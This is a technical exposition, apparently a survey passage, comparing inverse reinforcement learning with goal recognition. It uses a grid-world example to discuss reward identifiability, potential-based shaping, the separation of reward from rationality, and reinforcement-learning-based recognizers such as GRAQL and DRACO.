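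The model also assumes that chance has little effect on behavior, since its formula for uncertain outcomes is only an approximation. A later version, maximum *causal* entropy IRL, removes this assumption by making each action depend only on what has happened so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. In this formulation, the actor is again Boltzmann-rational, with a Q-function that accounts for randomness in the actor's later choices.

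Economists arrived at the same model separately. In their version, the actor always picks the best option, but its tastes change from moment to moment in ways the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that with suitable scaling the two versions predict identical behavior, so no amount of data can show whether the actor is choosing somewhat randomly or following its changing tastes.

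### What one walk leaves open

A single walk shows what the actor does in only a few cells. The destination reward and the row penalty lead to the same actions in those cells but different actions in most of the others, so the observer can learn more by starting the actor somewhere else.

Suppose the actor starts at (0,4), in the top left corner. An optimal actor with the row penalty goes straight down to the bottom row and then has no reason to go anywhere in particular. An optimal actor with the destination reward takes one of the 70 shortest routes to A, and 69 of them include a move east before reaching the bottom row. An early move east therefore rules out the row penalty, and stopping at (0,0) rules out the destination reward. Only the route that goes south four times and then east four times fits both.

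With Boltzmann actors, a demonstration makes some rewards more probable without ruling out the others. If the second walk goes east along the top row and then south to A, the posterior probability of the destination reward rises from 0.84 to 0.99. If the actor instead goes south four times and stays at (0,0) for four time steps, the destination reward falls to 0.33 and the row penalty becomes the most probable, at 0.65.

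### What a complete policy leaves open

Now suppose the observer knows exactly what the actor does in every cell, including the probability of every mistake. This still isn't enough to determine the reward. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward like this:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. It subtracts Φ(s) from the reward when the actor leaves state s and adds the discounted potential of the next state. Along any path these terms cancel, except the one for the starting state, which is the same whatever the actor does. Every Q-value in s shifts by −Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that a Boltzmann actor's behavior doesn't change either, because the shift cancels in its action probabilities.

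The new reward can look nothing like the old one. If Φ(s) is the value of cell s under the destination reward, the shaped reward at (2,0) is 0 for going east, −0.81 for staying, and −1.54 for going west or north. Staying at A now gives a reward of 0, and the only nonzero rewards are penalties for straying from a shortest route to A. An actor with this reward still behaves exactly like one that wants to be at A, from every starting cell.

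*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that lead to a given policy π in the maximum-entropy model. In its simplest form, with a constant policy and β = 1, it is:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

One can choose ν freely, and each choice gives a different reward function. The grid has 105 combinations of a cell and an available action, so a reward function consists of 105 numbers. The policy in effect determines 80 of them and leaves one free number for each of the 25 cells. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behavior can't reveal the rewards in situations the actor never encounters.

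The usual remedy is to add an assumption. Economists often assume they know the reward of one action in every state, an approach Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). On the grid, one could assume that staying put is always worth 0, which fixes all 25 free numbers. But if the actor has the destination reward, this assumption is false at A. The method would then return a reward of 9 for entering A and −9 for leaving it, which fits the actor's behavior but isn't the actor's true reward.

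*Efficient Reward Identification* instead looks for the reward function with the fewest nonzero entries or the simplest mathematical structure. Another option is to let the reward depend only on the cell, not on the action. On this grid, an observer who knows β and the Boltzmann actor's complete policy can then determine the reward up to a constant added to every cell.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogs the changes to the reward that cannot be detected from each type of data, so that readers can check whether those changes affect a given application. For example, an observer who wants to predict the same actor on the same grid can use any of the shaped rewards.

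### Demonstrations in several environments

The shaping terms cancel only under the transition probabilities used to compute them, so the two rewards can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose someone swaps the actor's east and west controls. An actor with the destination reward presses "west" to go east and reaches A. The shaped reward still penalizes pressing anything but "east" in the bottom row, so an actor with that reward walks to the western edge and stays there.

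The observer can therefore also tell the two apart by watching the actor with its controls swapped. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for maximum-entropy actors, an observer can identify a reward from demonstrations of it in sufficiently different environments, or in one environment under two different discount factors. Two environments can be enough if they differ in the right way. Changing the starting cell doesn't resolve the ambiguity from shaping, because it leaves the transition probabilities unchanged.

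*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that a reward can transfer well enough to act well in a new environment without being fully identified, as long as the transition matrices of the demonstration environments are linearly independent.

Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which environments they come from. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed set of environments. The learner first goes through all of them in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the actor's behavior depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the error after n rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In their experiments,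 the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

Amin, Jiang and Singh proposed a more passive approach in 2017. Their learner acts on a person's behalf in one task after another, and the person demonstrates the right behavior only when the learner does something surprisingly bad. The problem is harder when other agents are involved. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when players follow a single fixed pair of policies, it can be impossible to recover a player's exact reward, so its goal is to recover a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behavior.

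### Separating reward from rationality

All these results assume that the observer knows how the actor turns its reward into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an actor as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its *planner*, a function that maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the actor's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

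Their first result is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward function R and policy π, there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. On the grid, the actor that keeps walking to A might want to be at A. Or it might want to be at B, at (0,4), and consistently confuse north with east. It would then head for A from every starting cell, so changing the start doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

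A result like this usually isn't very worrying, because one can prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three absurd explanations of a policy π:

- The actor has a reward of zero everywhere and follows π regardless.
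- The actor gets a reward of 1 for each action that π prescribes, and greedily takes whatever pays most right now.
- The actor gets −1 for each of those actions, and greedily takes whatever pays *least*.

Any program that produces the true pair can also produce π by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code turn π into any of these three explanations, so none of them can be much more complex than the true pair. The true pair is probably much more complex than they are, because it has to specify each of a person's biases and its strength. A preference for simplicity would then favor the absurd explanations. Also, if (p, R) is compatible with the policy, so is a pair only a couple of minus signs longer, in which the actor wants the exact opposite and is exactly wrong about how to get it.

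Observing the actor in more environments doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because an actor that is exactly wrong about everything behaves in every environment like a rational actor with the opposite reward. By contrast, Armstrong and Mindermann credit Amin and Singh with showing in 2016 that an observer can resolve the ambiguity that shaping causes by watching an optimal actor under all possible transition probabilities.

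The argument has weak points. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann must assume a "reasonable" one. Their claim that the true pair is complex is a conjecture, which they support with evidence about human biases. Few people would seriously consider an actor that is wrong about everything. Armstrong and Mindermann can accept this objection, because they argue that ruling out such an actor requires an assumption that doesn't come from the behavior. They call these assumptions *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

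### When the model of the actor is wrong

Most IRL methods make this assumption by fixing the planner in advance. If the observer knows that the actor is Boltzmann-rational with a positive β, the absurd pairs are ruled out and the identifiability results apply. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists the three standard choices as perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, all of which treat the actor as optimal apart from some noise. Skalse and Abate argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the relationship between people's preferences and their behavior is far more complex than these models, so some misspecification is practically unavoidable.

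If the observer gets only β wrong, the error is harmless because the inferred rewards are all too large or too small by the same factor. Villin and colleagues' main results assume a known β, but they show that their guarantees still hold when the model of the actor is wrong, with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the actor is. This is less reassuring for people with strong biases than for nearly optimal actors, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites findings that inferred rewards can be very sensitive to errors in the model of the actor.

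If an actor makes a systematic mistake that the observer doesn't account for, the observer can infer a precise but wrong reward. For example, an actor may want to reach A but falsely believe that the bottom row is muddy. It starts at (0,0), steps up to the second row, walks east and comes back down. An observer who knows that the row is dry, and assumes that the actor knows it too, will infer that the actor dislikes the bottom row. More walks like this will make the observer more confident, but the prediction that the actor will avoid the row will fail once someone tells the actor that it is dry. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the actor's.

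*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes collecting behavior on tasks where the observer already knows the reward, and using it to learn how to infer rewards from behavior. On the grid, one could pay the actor to go to various cells and see what mistakes it makes on the way. If the actor detoured through the second row on every paid trip to A, that would show that the detour is unrelated to what the actor wants. This approach also assumes that the actor makes the same mistakes when pursuing its own goals, which behavior alone can't confirm.

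## What separates the two, and when one reduces to the other

Goal recognition avoids many of the difficulties of IRL by starting from a list of goals. Under the right assumptions it is still a form of IRL, because a goal is a reward function of a very simple kind. The reduction needs four premises:

1. Each candidate goal G becomes a reward function R_G, which is −1 for every step until the actor reaches G and 0 from then on. If actions differ in cost, the reward is minus the cost. Maximizing the total reward then means following a lowest-cost plan.
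2. The prior gives each R_G the probability P(G), and gives every other reward function a probability of zero.
3. The actor is Boltzmann-rational in its single actions, with a β that the observer knows.
4. The observer knows the transition probabilities and sees every state and action.

The posterior is then

P(G | O) ∝ P(G) Πᵢ [ exp(β Q_G(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_G(sᵢ, b)) ]

where Q_G is the optimal Q-function for R_G. This is the Bayesian IRL formula with a short list in place of an infinite space. Ramachandran and Amir needed a random walk to explore that space, but here the observer solves one MDP per goal and compares a handful of numbers.

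Take the two moves east from (0,0) to (2,0), with β = 1, equal priors and no discounting. The actor can't leave the grid or stand still, so it has two possible moves at (0,0) and three at (1,0). If it is heading for A, going east from (1,0) means a total of 3 more steps, while going west or north means 5. The probability of east is therefore exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + 2 exp(−5)) = 0.79. The other entries work the same way:

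| Goal | First move east | Second move east | Likelihood | Posterior | Posterior from cost differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The two methods disagree because the cost-difference formula treats the whole observation sequence as a single event. If the actor is heading for C, that event has a probability of one half. Scoring the two moves separately gives each a probability of about one half, so their combined likelihood is about a quarter. This is close to the share of C's optimal plans that start with two moves east, which is 15 out of 70. The gap between the methods widens as the actor continues east. After four moves east, the posterior of A is 0.89 when actions are scored separately and 0.64 when cost differences are used.

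However, multiplying action probabilities can favor one goal over another even when the actor's moves waste the same number of steps for every goal. Suppose the actor steps east and then back west, wasting two steps. The cost-difference formula leaves all three goals at one third, but multiplying action probabilities gives A 0.52, B 0.31 and C 0.17. An actor heading for C has two good moves in both cells, so any particular move is less likely than if only one were good. Ziebart and colleagues objected to this same property in models that compare actions one at a time. The posterior is correct if the actor chooses step by step with this kind of noise, but if it chooses whole routes, the loop should have little effect.

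### Two details that change the answer

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the actor a positive reward for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, instead of −1 per step. Without discounting, an actor with this reward has no reason to prefer shorter paths. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9 it does, but the Q-values of its available moves differ by less than 0.16. At β = 1, the two moves east then give posteriors of 0.38, 0.28 and 0.34. The goals rank in the same order as with the −1 reward, but the moves now provide almost no evidence about which one the actor is pursuing. A much larger β would restore that evidence, so a β fitted with one kind of reward can't be reused with the other.

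The denominator, which Ramachandran and Amir's paper leaves out, also affects the posterior. Without it, A has a posterior of 0.997 and B ranks above C, even though the actor has moved away from B and towards C. C ranks lower only because it is farther away, which lowers all its Q-values.

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025) prove in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* that maximum-entropy IRL reduces to goal inference if every reward in the hypothesis space is about reaching some goal. A goal's posterior probability then depends on how much reward the demonstration collects for that goal, compared with all the paths the actor could have taken. They also construct an MDP in which an earlier method without this comparison imitates the wrong policy.

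### When the actor or the observer sees only part of what happens

Ramírez and Geffner connected the two lines of work in 2011. They kept the list of goals, the off-the-shelf planner and the incomplete observation sequence from their earlier papers. They added the Boltzmann-rational actor from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) and let the actor be uncertain about the state of the world.

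In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the actor has a belief b, a probability for every possible state, which it updates after each action and each thing it notices. The planner computes Q_G(a, b), the expected cost of reaching G by starting with action a from belief b. If the observer sees everything the actor does and notices, the likelihood is again a product over steps.

The product no longer works when the observations have gaps, because any number of unseen actions may lie between two visible ones. Ramírez and Geffner therefore simulate m complete runs of a Boltzmann-rational actor for each goal and count the runs, m_O, that contain the observed actions in the right order. The likelihood is approximately m_O / m. This ratio estimates the sum over all possible behavior, which their 2010 formula had replaced with its largest term.

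Ramírez and Geffner tested this in three domains with three to five goals each, using 10,000 simulated runs per goal. In one, an actor wants to cook one of five dishes but has to search the cupboards for the ingredients. The recognizer ranked the true dish first in 73% of the problems when 30% of the actions were visible, and in 95% when 70% were visible. In another, set in an office, the actor wants to print an article, get a coffee or do both. There the recognizer always ranked the true goal first, even with 30% of the actions visible. These actors were about as easy to recognize as possible, because they always took the action that looked best under the recognizer's own model. Ramírez and Geffner left the case where the actor's model differs from the recognizer's for future work.

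They did suggest one extension that relaxes the shared model. An observer who doesn't know what the actor believes at the start can list several possible beliefs and infer the goal and the belief together. This could handle the actor that wrongly thinks the bottom row is muddy, but only if someone thought to include that belief in the list.

### Aims that are not destinations

The first premise only works for goals that an actor can complete. Many aims are ongoing, such as keeping a door shut or staying off the main road. IRL can handle these because a reward function can express them. The row penalty, for example, expresses avoidance by subtracting reward for every time step the actor spends above the bottom row.

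Suppose an actor with the row penalty paces back and forth between (0,0) and (1,0). A recognizer whose only hypotheses are A, B and C treats the pacing as a very inefficient walk. Each loop adds a little evidence for A because of the side effect described above, and after five loops A has a posterior of 0.93.

In principle, goals can express much more than this, because every discounted-reward MDP has an equivalent goal MDP. The usual conversion subtracts every reward from a constant to get a positive cost, and replaces the discount with a 1 − γ chance at each step of entering a goal state, which ends the run. For the row penalty with γ = 0.9, each step has a cost of 1 in the bottom row and 2 above it, and a 10% chance of ending the run.

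Reward functions can be encoded as planning problems that share one goal, reaching the end of the run, and differ only in their costs. This encoding is correct but of little use to a goal recognizer, because goal recognition as planning assumes that the observer knows the costs and is uncertain about the goal.

A more practical solution is to add information to the state. If the state records whether the actor has ever left the bottom row, "arrive at A without having left the bottom row" becomes an ordinary goal. Wantlin and colleagues tried something similar with simulated ants that had learned to run, jump or flip, none of which has a natural goal state. They let the inferred goal include the position and velocity of the ant's torso, and their method imitated the ants better than two rival methods. They acknowledge that some reward functions don't describe reaching a goal, and that a suitable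 larger state space may be hard to design.

### Unknown costs and trade-offs

Unknown costs are easier to include in a list of hypotheses, at least at first. The recognizer could list each destination twice, once with a dry bottom row and once with a muddy one where a move east costs 3. After the two moves east, the three muddy hypotheses together have a posterior of less than 3%, since an actor who minded the mud would probably have gone north. The recognizer therefore infers something about the costs as well as the goal.

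The list of hypotheses soon gets too long, though. If each of the 80 possible moves could have one of two costs, there would be more than 10²⁴ hypotheses. IRL can avoid this by giving weights to features, so that one weight for mud covers every muddy cell. A recognizer can also keep its list of goals and learn from demonstrations how the actor pursues each one, as *GRAIL* does.

Weights can also express trade-offs, which a STRIPS goal can't, because an actor has either achieved all the facts in its goal or it hasn't. In the office domain, the recognizer chooses among "article", "coffee" and "both". Someone who wants the article and would also take a coffee if the machine is nearby fits none of the three. One could add "coffee if it takes fewer than five extra steps" as a fourth goal and "fewer than six" as a fifth, but this is an awkward way to estimate a weight.

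### Actors that change their minds

The reduction also assumes that the actor's reward stays the same from start to finish. Suppose the actor sets out for A, walks two cells east, and then decides to go to B instead. It walks four cells north to (2,4) and then two cells west to B. After the first two moves north, the fixed-goal calculation gives C a posterior of 0.89. That is a reasonable mistake, because a direct walk to C would look the same. But C is still at 0.81 after the first move west, and B is only at 0.64 when the actor is standing on it, because the two early moves east still count against B.

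Letting the goal change fixes this. Suppose that after each move there is a 10% chance that the actor picks a new goal at random from the three. The posterior probability of B is then 0.69 after the first move west and 0.94 on arrival. This adds only one parameter, but the hypotheses are now sequences of goals.

Baker and colleagues compared models of this kind with people's judgments. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and were told that it was an intelligent alien. The researchers tested three versions of the reduction and a simple heuristic:

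- In the fixed-goal model, the actor pursues one goal until it gets there.
- In the changing-goal model, it may switch to another goal after any move.
- In the subgoal model, it may want to pass through some other cell on the way to its final goal.
- The heuristic looks only at the latest move and assumes that the actor is going wherever that move points.

In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations of an alien in a maze with three marked goals and a wall. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien from different starting cells. They then judged whether the alien would go straight to its goal from a new cell or take a detour through the suspected subgoal. The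 table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the average ratings.

| Experiment | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2. Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3. Future path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The most informative cases in the first experiment had a gap in the wall. When the alien walked around the wall even though the gap was a shortcut to B, people thought it was probably not going to B. If it then turned towards B anyway, they changed their minds almost immediately. The changing-goal model's inferences shifted in the same way, while the fixed-goal model still gave A a higher probability. To fit people's ratings at all, the fixed-goal model needed a β of 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model, because it could only account for a change of goal as noise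 in the alien's actions.

Some of these differences are less impressive than they look. The heuristic reached 0.96 in the first experiment because most of the animations didn't distinguish between the models. In the second, the fixed-goal and subgoal models had to give the same answer at every point along a path, so they had little chance of doing well. The mazes were small, and the participants all came from the MIT subject pool. The models were also given the movement costs, and the researchers assumed that people had roughly the same costs in mind.

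Baker and colleagues conclude that one can describe people's goal inferences as approximately rational inverse planning, and that people use different kinds of goals in different situations. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's inferences also gave the highest probability to the paths they had watched. This suggests that people infer what kind of goal an actor has, as well as which one. A recognizer could do the same by putting a prior over several kinds of hypotheses, but it would then have a much larger space to search.

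### Actors that plan badly

A Boltzmann-rational actor knows the value of every action and sometimes picks a bad one anyway. People more often err by carrying out a bad plan perfectly. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, give the example of an actor in a maze with locked doors and single-use keys. The actor uses its only key on the nearest door and gets closer to the gem it wants, but can no longer reach the gem.

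The 2010 cost-difference formula can't recognize this goal. No plan contains the observed actions and still reaches the gem, so c(G,O) is infinite and the likelihood is zero. A human observer would have little trouble telling which gem the actor wanted.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model an actor that searches a limited number of states, carries out the most promising partial plan it finds, and then plans again. The recognizer keeps a set of guesses about the actor's goal and current plan, and reweights them after each observation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with the reduction, implemented as Bayesian IRL with one reward function per goal, a uniform prior and a Boltzmann policy.

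On ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, their method's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight human observers, a very small sample. The reduction's correlation was 0.51, even though the researchers gave it the paths in advance so that it could concentrate its computation on the relevant states. After an actor turned back for a second key, the reduction still favored the wrong gem, because a Boltzmann actor is fairly likely to undo its own steps by accident.

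The reduction did much better at naming the right goal. Three quarters of the way through a path, and with the same help, it ranked the true goal first in 80% to 100% of problems, depending on the domain. The new method did so in 67% to 91%, even though its own actor model had generated the inefficient paths in the test. The reduction usually assigned much lower probabilities to its correct answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the assumption of random actions. Their choice of reward may also contribute, since they rewarded the actor only for reaching the goal and used a discount factor of 0.9, which nearly eliminated the evidence on the grid.

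### What a short list does to reward ambiguity

On the grid, even a complete policy leaves 25 numbers in the reward function undetermined, whereas a list of three goals has no free numbers to determine. Goals A, B and C require different actions in most cells, so enough walks from enough starting cells will eventually single out one of them.

But the list achieves this only because whoever wrote it excluded the alternatives in advance, including R_A but not the more complicated shaped version of it. If the shaped version is added as a fourth hypothesis, the two moves east give it and R_A a posterior of 0.43 each, and C falls to 0.14. The two versions of A will stay tied whatever the actor does next on this grid.

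A finite list of goals also doesn't help when two goals call for the same behavior. If one person goes to A to meet a friend and another goes there to collect a parcel, a recognizer that observes only their movements can't distinguish the two goals, so the ratio of the posteriors stays equal to the ratio of the priors.

The list of hypotheses also does not separate the actor's reward from its rationality. The third premise rules out an actor that wants to avoid A and is exactly wrong about how to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies equally to goal recognition and IRL, but it is easier to overlook when the hypotheses have sensible names like "go to A".

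### Data, timing and new environments

In practice, researchers use the two methods for different jobs:

| | Goal recognition as planning | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | A finite list of goals | Usually a continuous space of reward functions |
| Data | Often part of a single run, with gaps | Usually several complete runs |
| Timing | While the actor is still acting | Usually after the demonstrations are over |
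| Output | A ranking or a probability for each goal | A reward function, or a distribution over them |

Most of these differences follow from the first. Two moves were enough to raise the probability of A from one third to 0.74 because there were only two alternatives to A. A single walk cannot determine the 105 numbers of an unrestricted reward function.

Like goal recognition, the reduction updates its answer after each observation, but it does most of the computation in advance. Instead of calling a planner after each observation, the observer solves an MDP for every goal before the actor moves, and each update then takes almost no computation. The same formula applies to a 25-cell grid and to a realistic problem, but it is easy to compute only for the grid. In the maze with keys and gems, which has about 100,000 states, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that the reduction without help took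 3,326 seconds of preparation and 0.12 seconds per step. Even then, its value estimates hadn't converged, and its answers were no better than chance. Their own method took 3.3 seconds at the start and 0.7 seconds per step.

Both a goal and a reward function can be useful in a new environment. If someone swaps the actor's controls, an observer who knows that the goal is A can plan a new route to it. A shaped reward fails in this case, so a goal label can be safer to carry over. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that infants under a year old expect an actor to keep its goal and take the most efficient new route when the environment changes.

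A goal label stops being useful when the new environment doesn't contain that goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes a description of researchers using IRL to learn cost functions from expert drivers and then guide self-driving vehicles in places the demonstrations didn't cover. A preference for keeping a safe distance applies on any road, but knowing that a driver was heading for exit 12 doesn't help a vehicle drive on a road without that exit.

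## Recognizers that learn a policy for each goal by reinforcement learning

An observer that treats goal recognition as Bayesian IRL with one reward function per goal needs the transition probabilities to compute a Q-function for each goal. A newer group of recognizers instead learns the Q-functions or policies by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts in an environment, receives rewards, and gradually finds a policy that collects more of them.

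IRL infers a reward from behavior, but here the designer writes a reward for each candidate goal, such as 100 for reaching A. The program then learns a policy for each goal, which describes how an actor with that reward would behave. To recognize a goal, it compares the actor's observed behavior with each policy and picks the goal whose policy fits best. The designers of the first such system considered inferring a reward redundant.

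Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues, in *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition*, call these recognizers "model-free" because nobody has to write down what the actions do. However, the recognizers need a simulator that can generate as much experience as they need. A simulator is still a kind of domain model, although the recognizer can only run it and can't inspect how it works.

### One Q-table per goal

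In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi introduced Goal Recognition as Q-Learning, or GRAQL. A Q-table holds one number for each combination of a state and an action. GRAQL learns a separate table for each candidate goal:

1. The designer sets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9.
2. The learner makes 500 attempts, called episodes. It acts at random at first and takes the best action it knows almost every time by the end.
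3. After each step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the learner moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

If the table's values start at zero, they stay at zero until the learner first reaches the goal. After that, value spreads backward from the goal one step at a time. This fits the results of a comparison between 500, 10,000 and 30,000 training episodes. The resulting plans differed in length by only about 5%, and the shorter training sometimes did better. Often the most important factor was whether the learner had reached the goal at least once.

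### Three ways to score the observations

GRAQL offers three measures of how well a goal g fits the observed states and actions. The simplest, *MaxUtil*, adds up the Q-values of the observed actions:

MaxUtil(g) = Σᵢ Q_g(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The other two need action probabilities, which GRAQL gets from the Q-values:

π_g(a | s) = Q_g(s, a) / Σ_b Q_g(s, b)

GRAQL computes probabilities by dividing each Q-value by the total. The paper calls this a softmax, but a softmax would exponentiate the Q-values first, as the Boltzmann formula does. If a Q-table contains negative values, GRAQL first adds a constant to make them non-negative. Adding this constant changes the probabilities, whereas in a softmax it would cancel out.

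The second measure uses *KL-divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. GRAQL compares π_g with a policy π_O that takes each observed action with probability 1:

KL(g) = Σᵢ π_g(aᵢ | sᵢ) log [ π_g(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_O(aᵢ | sᵢ) ]

The third, *divergence point*, looks for the first observed action that would be very unlikely under the goal's policy:

DP(g) = −min { t : π_g(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) ≤ δ }

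The researchers set δ to 0.1. A later divergence gives a lower number and therefore a better fit.

The table shows the two moves east from (0,0) to (2,0) on the familiar grid, assuming that the learner has found the exact Q-values.

| Goal | Q, first move | Q, second move | MaxUtil | Probability, first move | Probability, second move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.9 | 81.0 | 153.9 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
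| B | 59.0 | 53.1 | 112.2 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| C | 47.8 | 53.1 | 101.0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

All three measures have trouble with this example. MaxUtil ranks A first, but it puts B above C even though the actor has moved away from B. It favors nearby goals, as Bayesian IRL would without its denominator. GRAQL's algorithm picks the goal with the *lowest* score, so MaxUtil also needs a minus sign that the paper leaves out.

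The printed KL formula does worse and selects B. Since π_O is 1 for every observed action, each term is p log p, where p is the action's probability under the goal. This is lowest when p is about 0.37 and rises again as p approaches 1, so a goal that makes the observed action certain scores no better than one that makes it impossible. Swapping π_g and π_O would fix this. Each term would then be −log p, and the total would rank the goals by the product of their action probabilities, with A first, then C, then B. The printed formula also ranks goals sensibly when all the probabilities are below 0.37, which is more likely when the actor has many actions to choose from.

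The divergence point measure leaves all three goals tied. With exact Q-values, no move on this grid has a probability below 0.22 under any goal, so none can fall to the threshold of 0.1. A real softmax would have separated the goals easily. For an actor heading to A, it would give the first move east a probability of 0.999999 instead of 0.55.

### GRAQL against a planner

The researchers compared GRAQL with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 recognizer in three domains: stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi, and a navigation grid called SkGrid. They generated the simulators automatically from planning models so both methods could work on the same problems. Each domain had ten problems with four candidate goals, which they picked by hand to be hard to tell apart.

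Each problem came in seven versions, 210 in total. In five of them, the actor behaved optimally and the recognizer saw between 10% and 100% of its steps. In the other two, the actor took two bad steps and two more to recover, and the recognizer saw half or all of the sequence. The paper calls this noise, but the observations were correct. The test did not include the harder case for Ramírez and Geffner's method, in which the recognizer sees actions that never happened.

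The table shows average F-scores, which combine *precision* (the share of returned goals that are correct) and *recall* (the share of true goals that the recognizer returns).

| Domain | Actor | MaxUtil | KL | Divergence point | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Optimal | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Hanoi | Optimal | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| SkGrid | Optimal | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
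| Blocks | With detour | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Hanoi | With detour | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| SkGrid | With detour | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

GRAQL does better in most rows, but the planner beats all three of GRAQL's measures in SkGrid when the actor makes a detour. The best measure varies by row, and a user would have to choose one before knowing how the actor behaves. With half of a detour visible in Blocks, the KL score falls to 0.40, compared with 0.71 for the planner.

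*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* mainly reports accuracy, which it defines in a way that is unusual for this field. Ramírez and Geffner counted a problem as solved if the true goal ranked first, alone or in a tie. The newer definition scores each candidate goal as a separate yes-or-no question, so a recognizer also gets credit for rejecting wrong goals. With four candidates, a recognizer that names a single wrong goal still scores 0.5, because it correctly rejects the other two wrong goals. MaxUtil's accuracy of 0.80 in SkGrid with 10% of the steps visible therefore means that it named the right goal in 60% of problems.

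This definition also penalizes ties heavily. In Blocks, the planner's accuracy dropped from 0.96 when all steps were visible to 0.44 when 10% were. At 10%, it still returned the true goal in nine problems out of ten, as often as MaxUtil did, but usually with two or three others. The average sequence in Blocks has eight steps, so 10% is about one action, and a tie may be the right answer. The planner's published scores are consistent with one another only if it had five candidate goals per problem instead of four, so its accuracies aren't strictly comparable with GRAQL's.

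GRAQL also had the advantage of using both states and actions, while the planner used only actions. One state that shows the actor next to a goal is much stronger evidence than the action "east". With only the actions, MaxUtil still did well in Blocks and Hanoi, but its precision in SkGrid fell to 0.23, about what guessing would give.

### Neural networks in place of tables

A Q-table can't list every position and movement of a robot arm, because these vary continuously. According to Amado and colleagues, Fang and colleagues used neural networks in 2023 to extend GRAQL to continuous problems like this. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* introduced another neural system, Deep Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization (DRACO).

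DRACO trains two networks for each goal. One, the policy network, takes in a state and returns a probability distribution over actions. The other estimates how much reward will follow from a state, which helps to train the first. The input can be an image or a list of joint positions. A reward that arrives only at the goal would make learning slow, so the designers wrote one that improves with every step closer:

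R_g(s, a) = −(distance from g after taking action a in s)

The learned policies don't have to be optimal, as long as the policy for each goal matches the behavior of an actor pursuing that goal more closely than the behavior of an actor pursuing any other.

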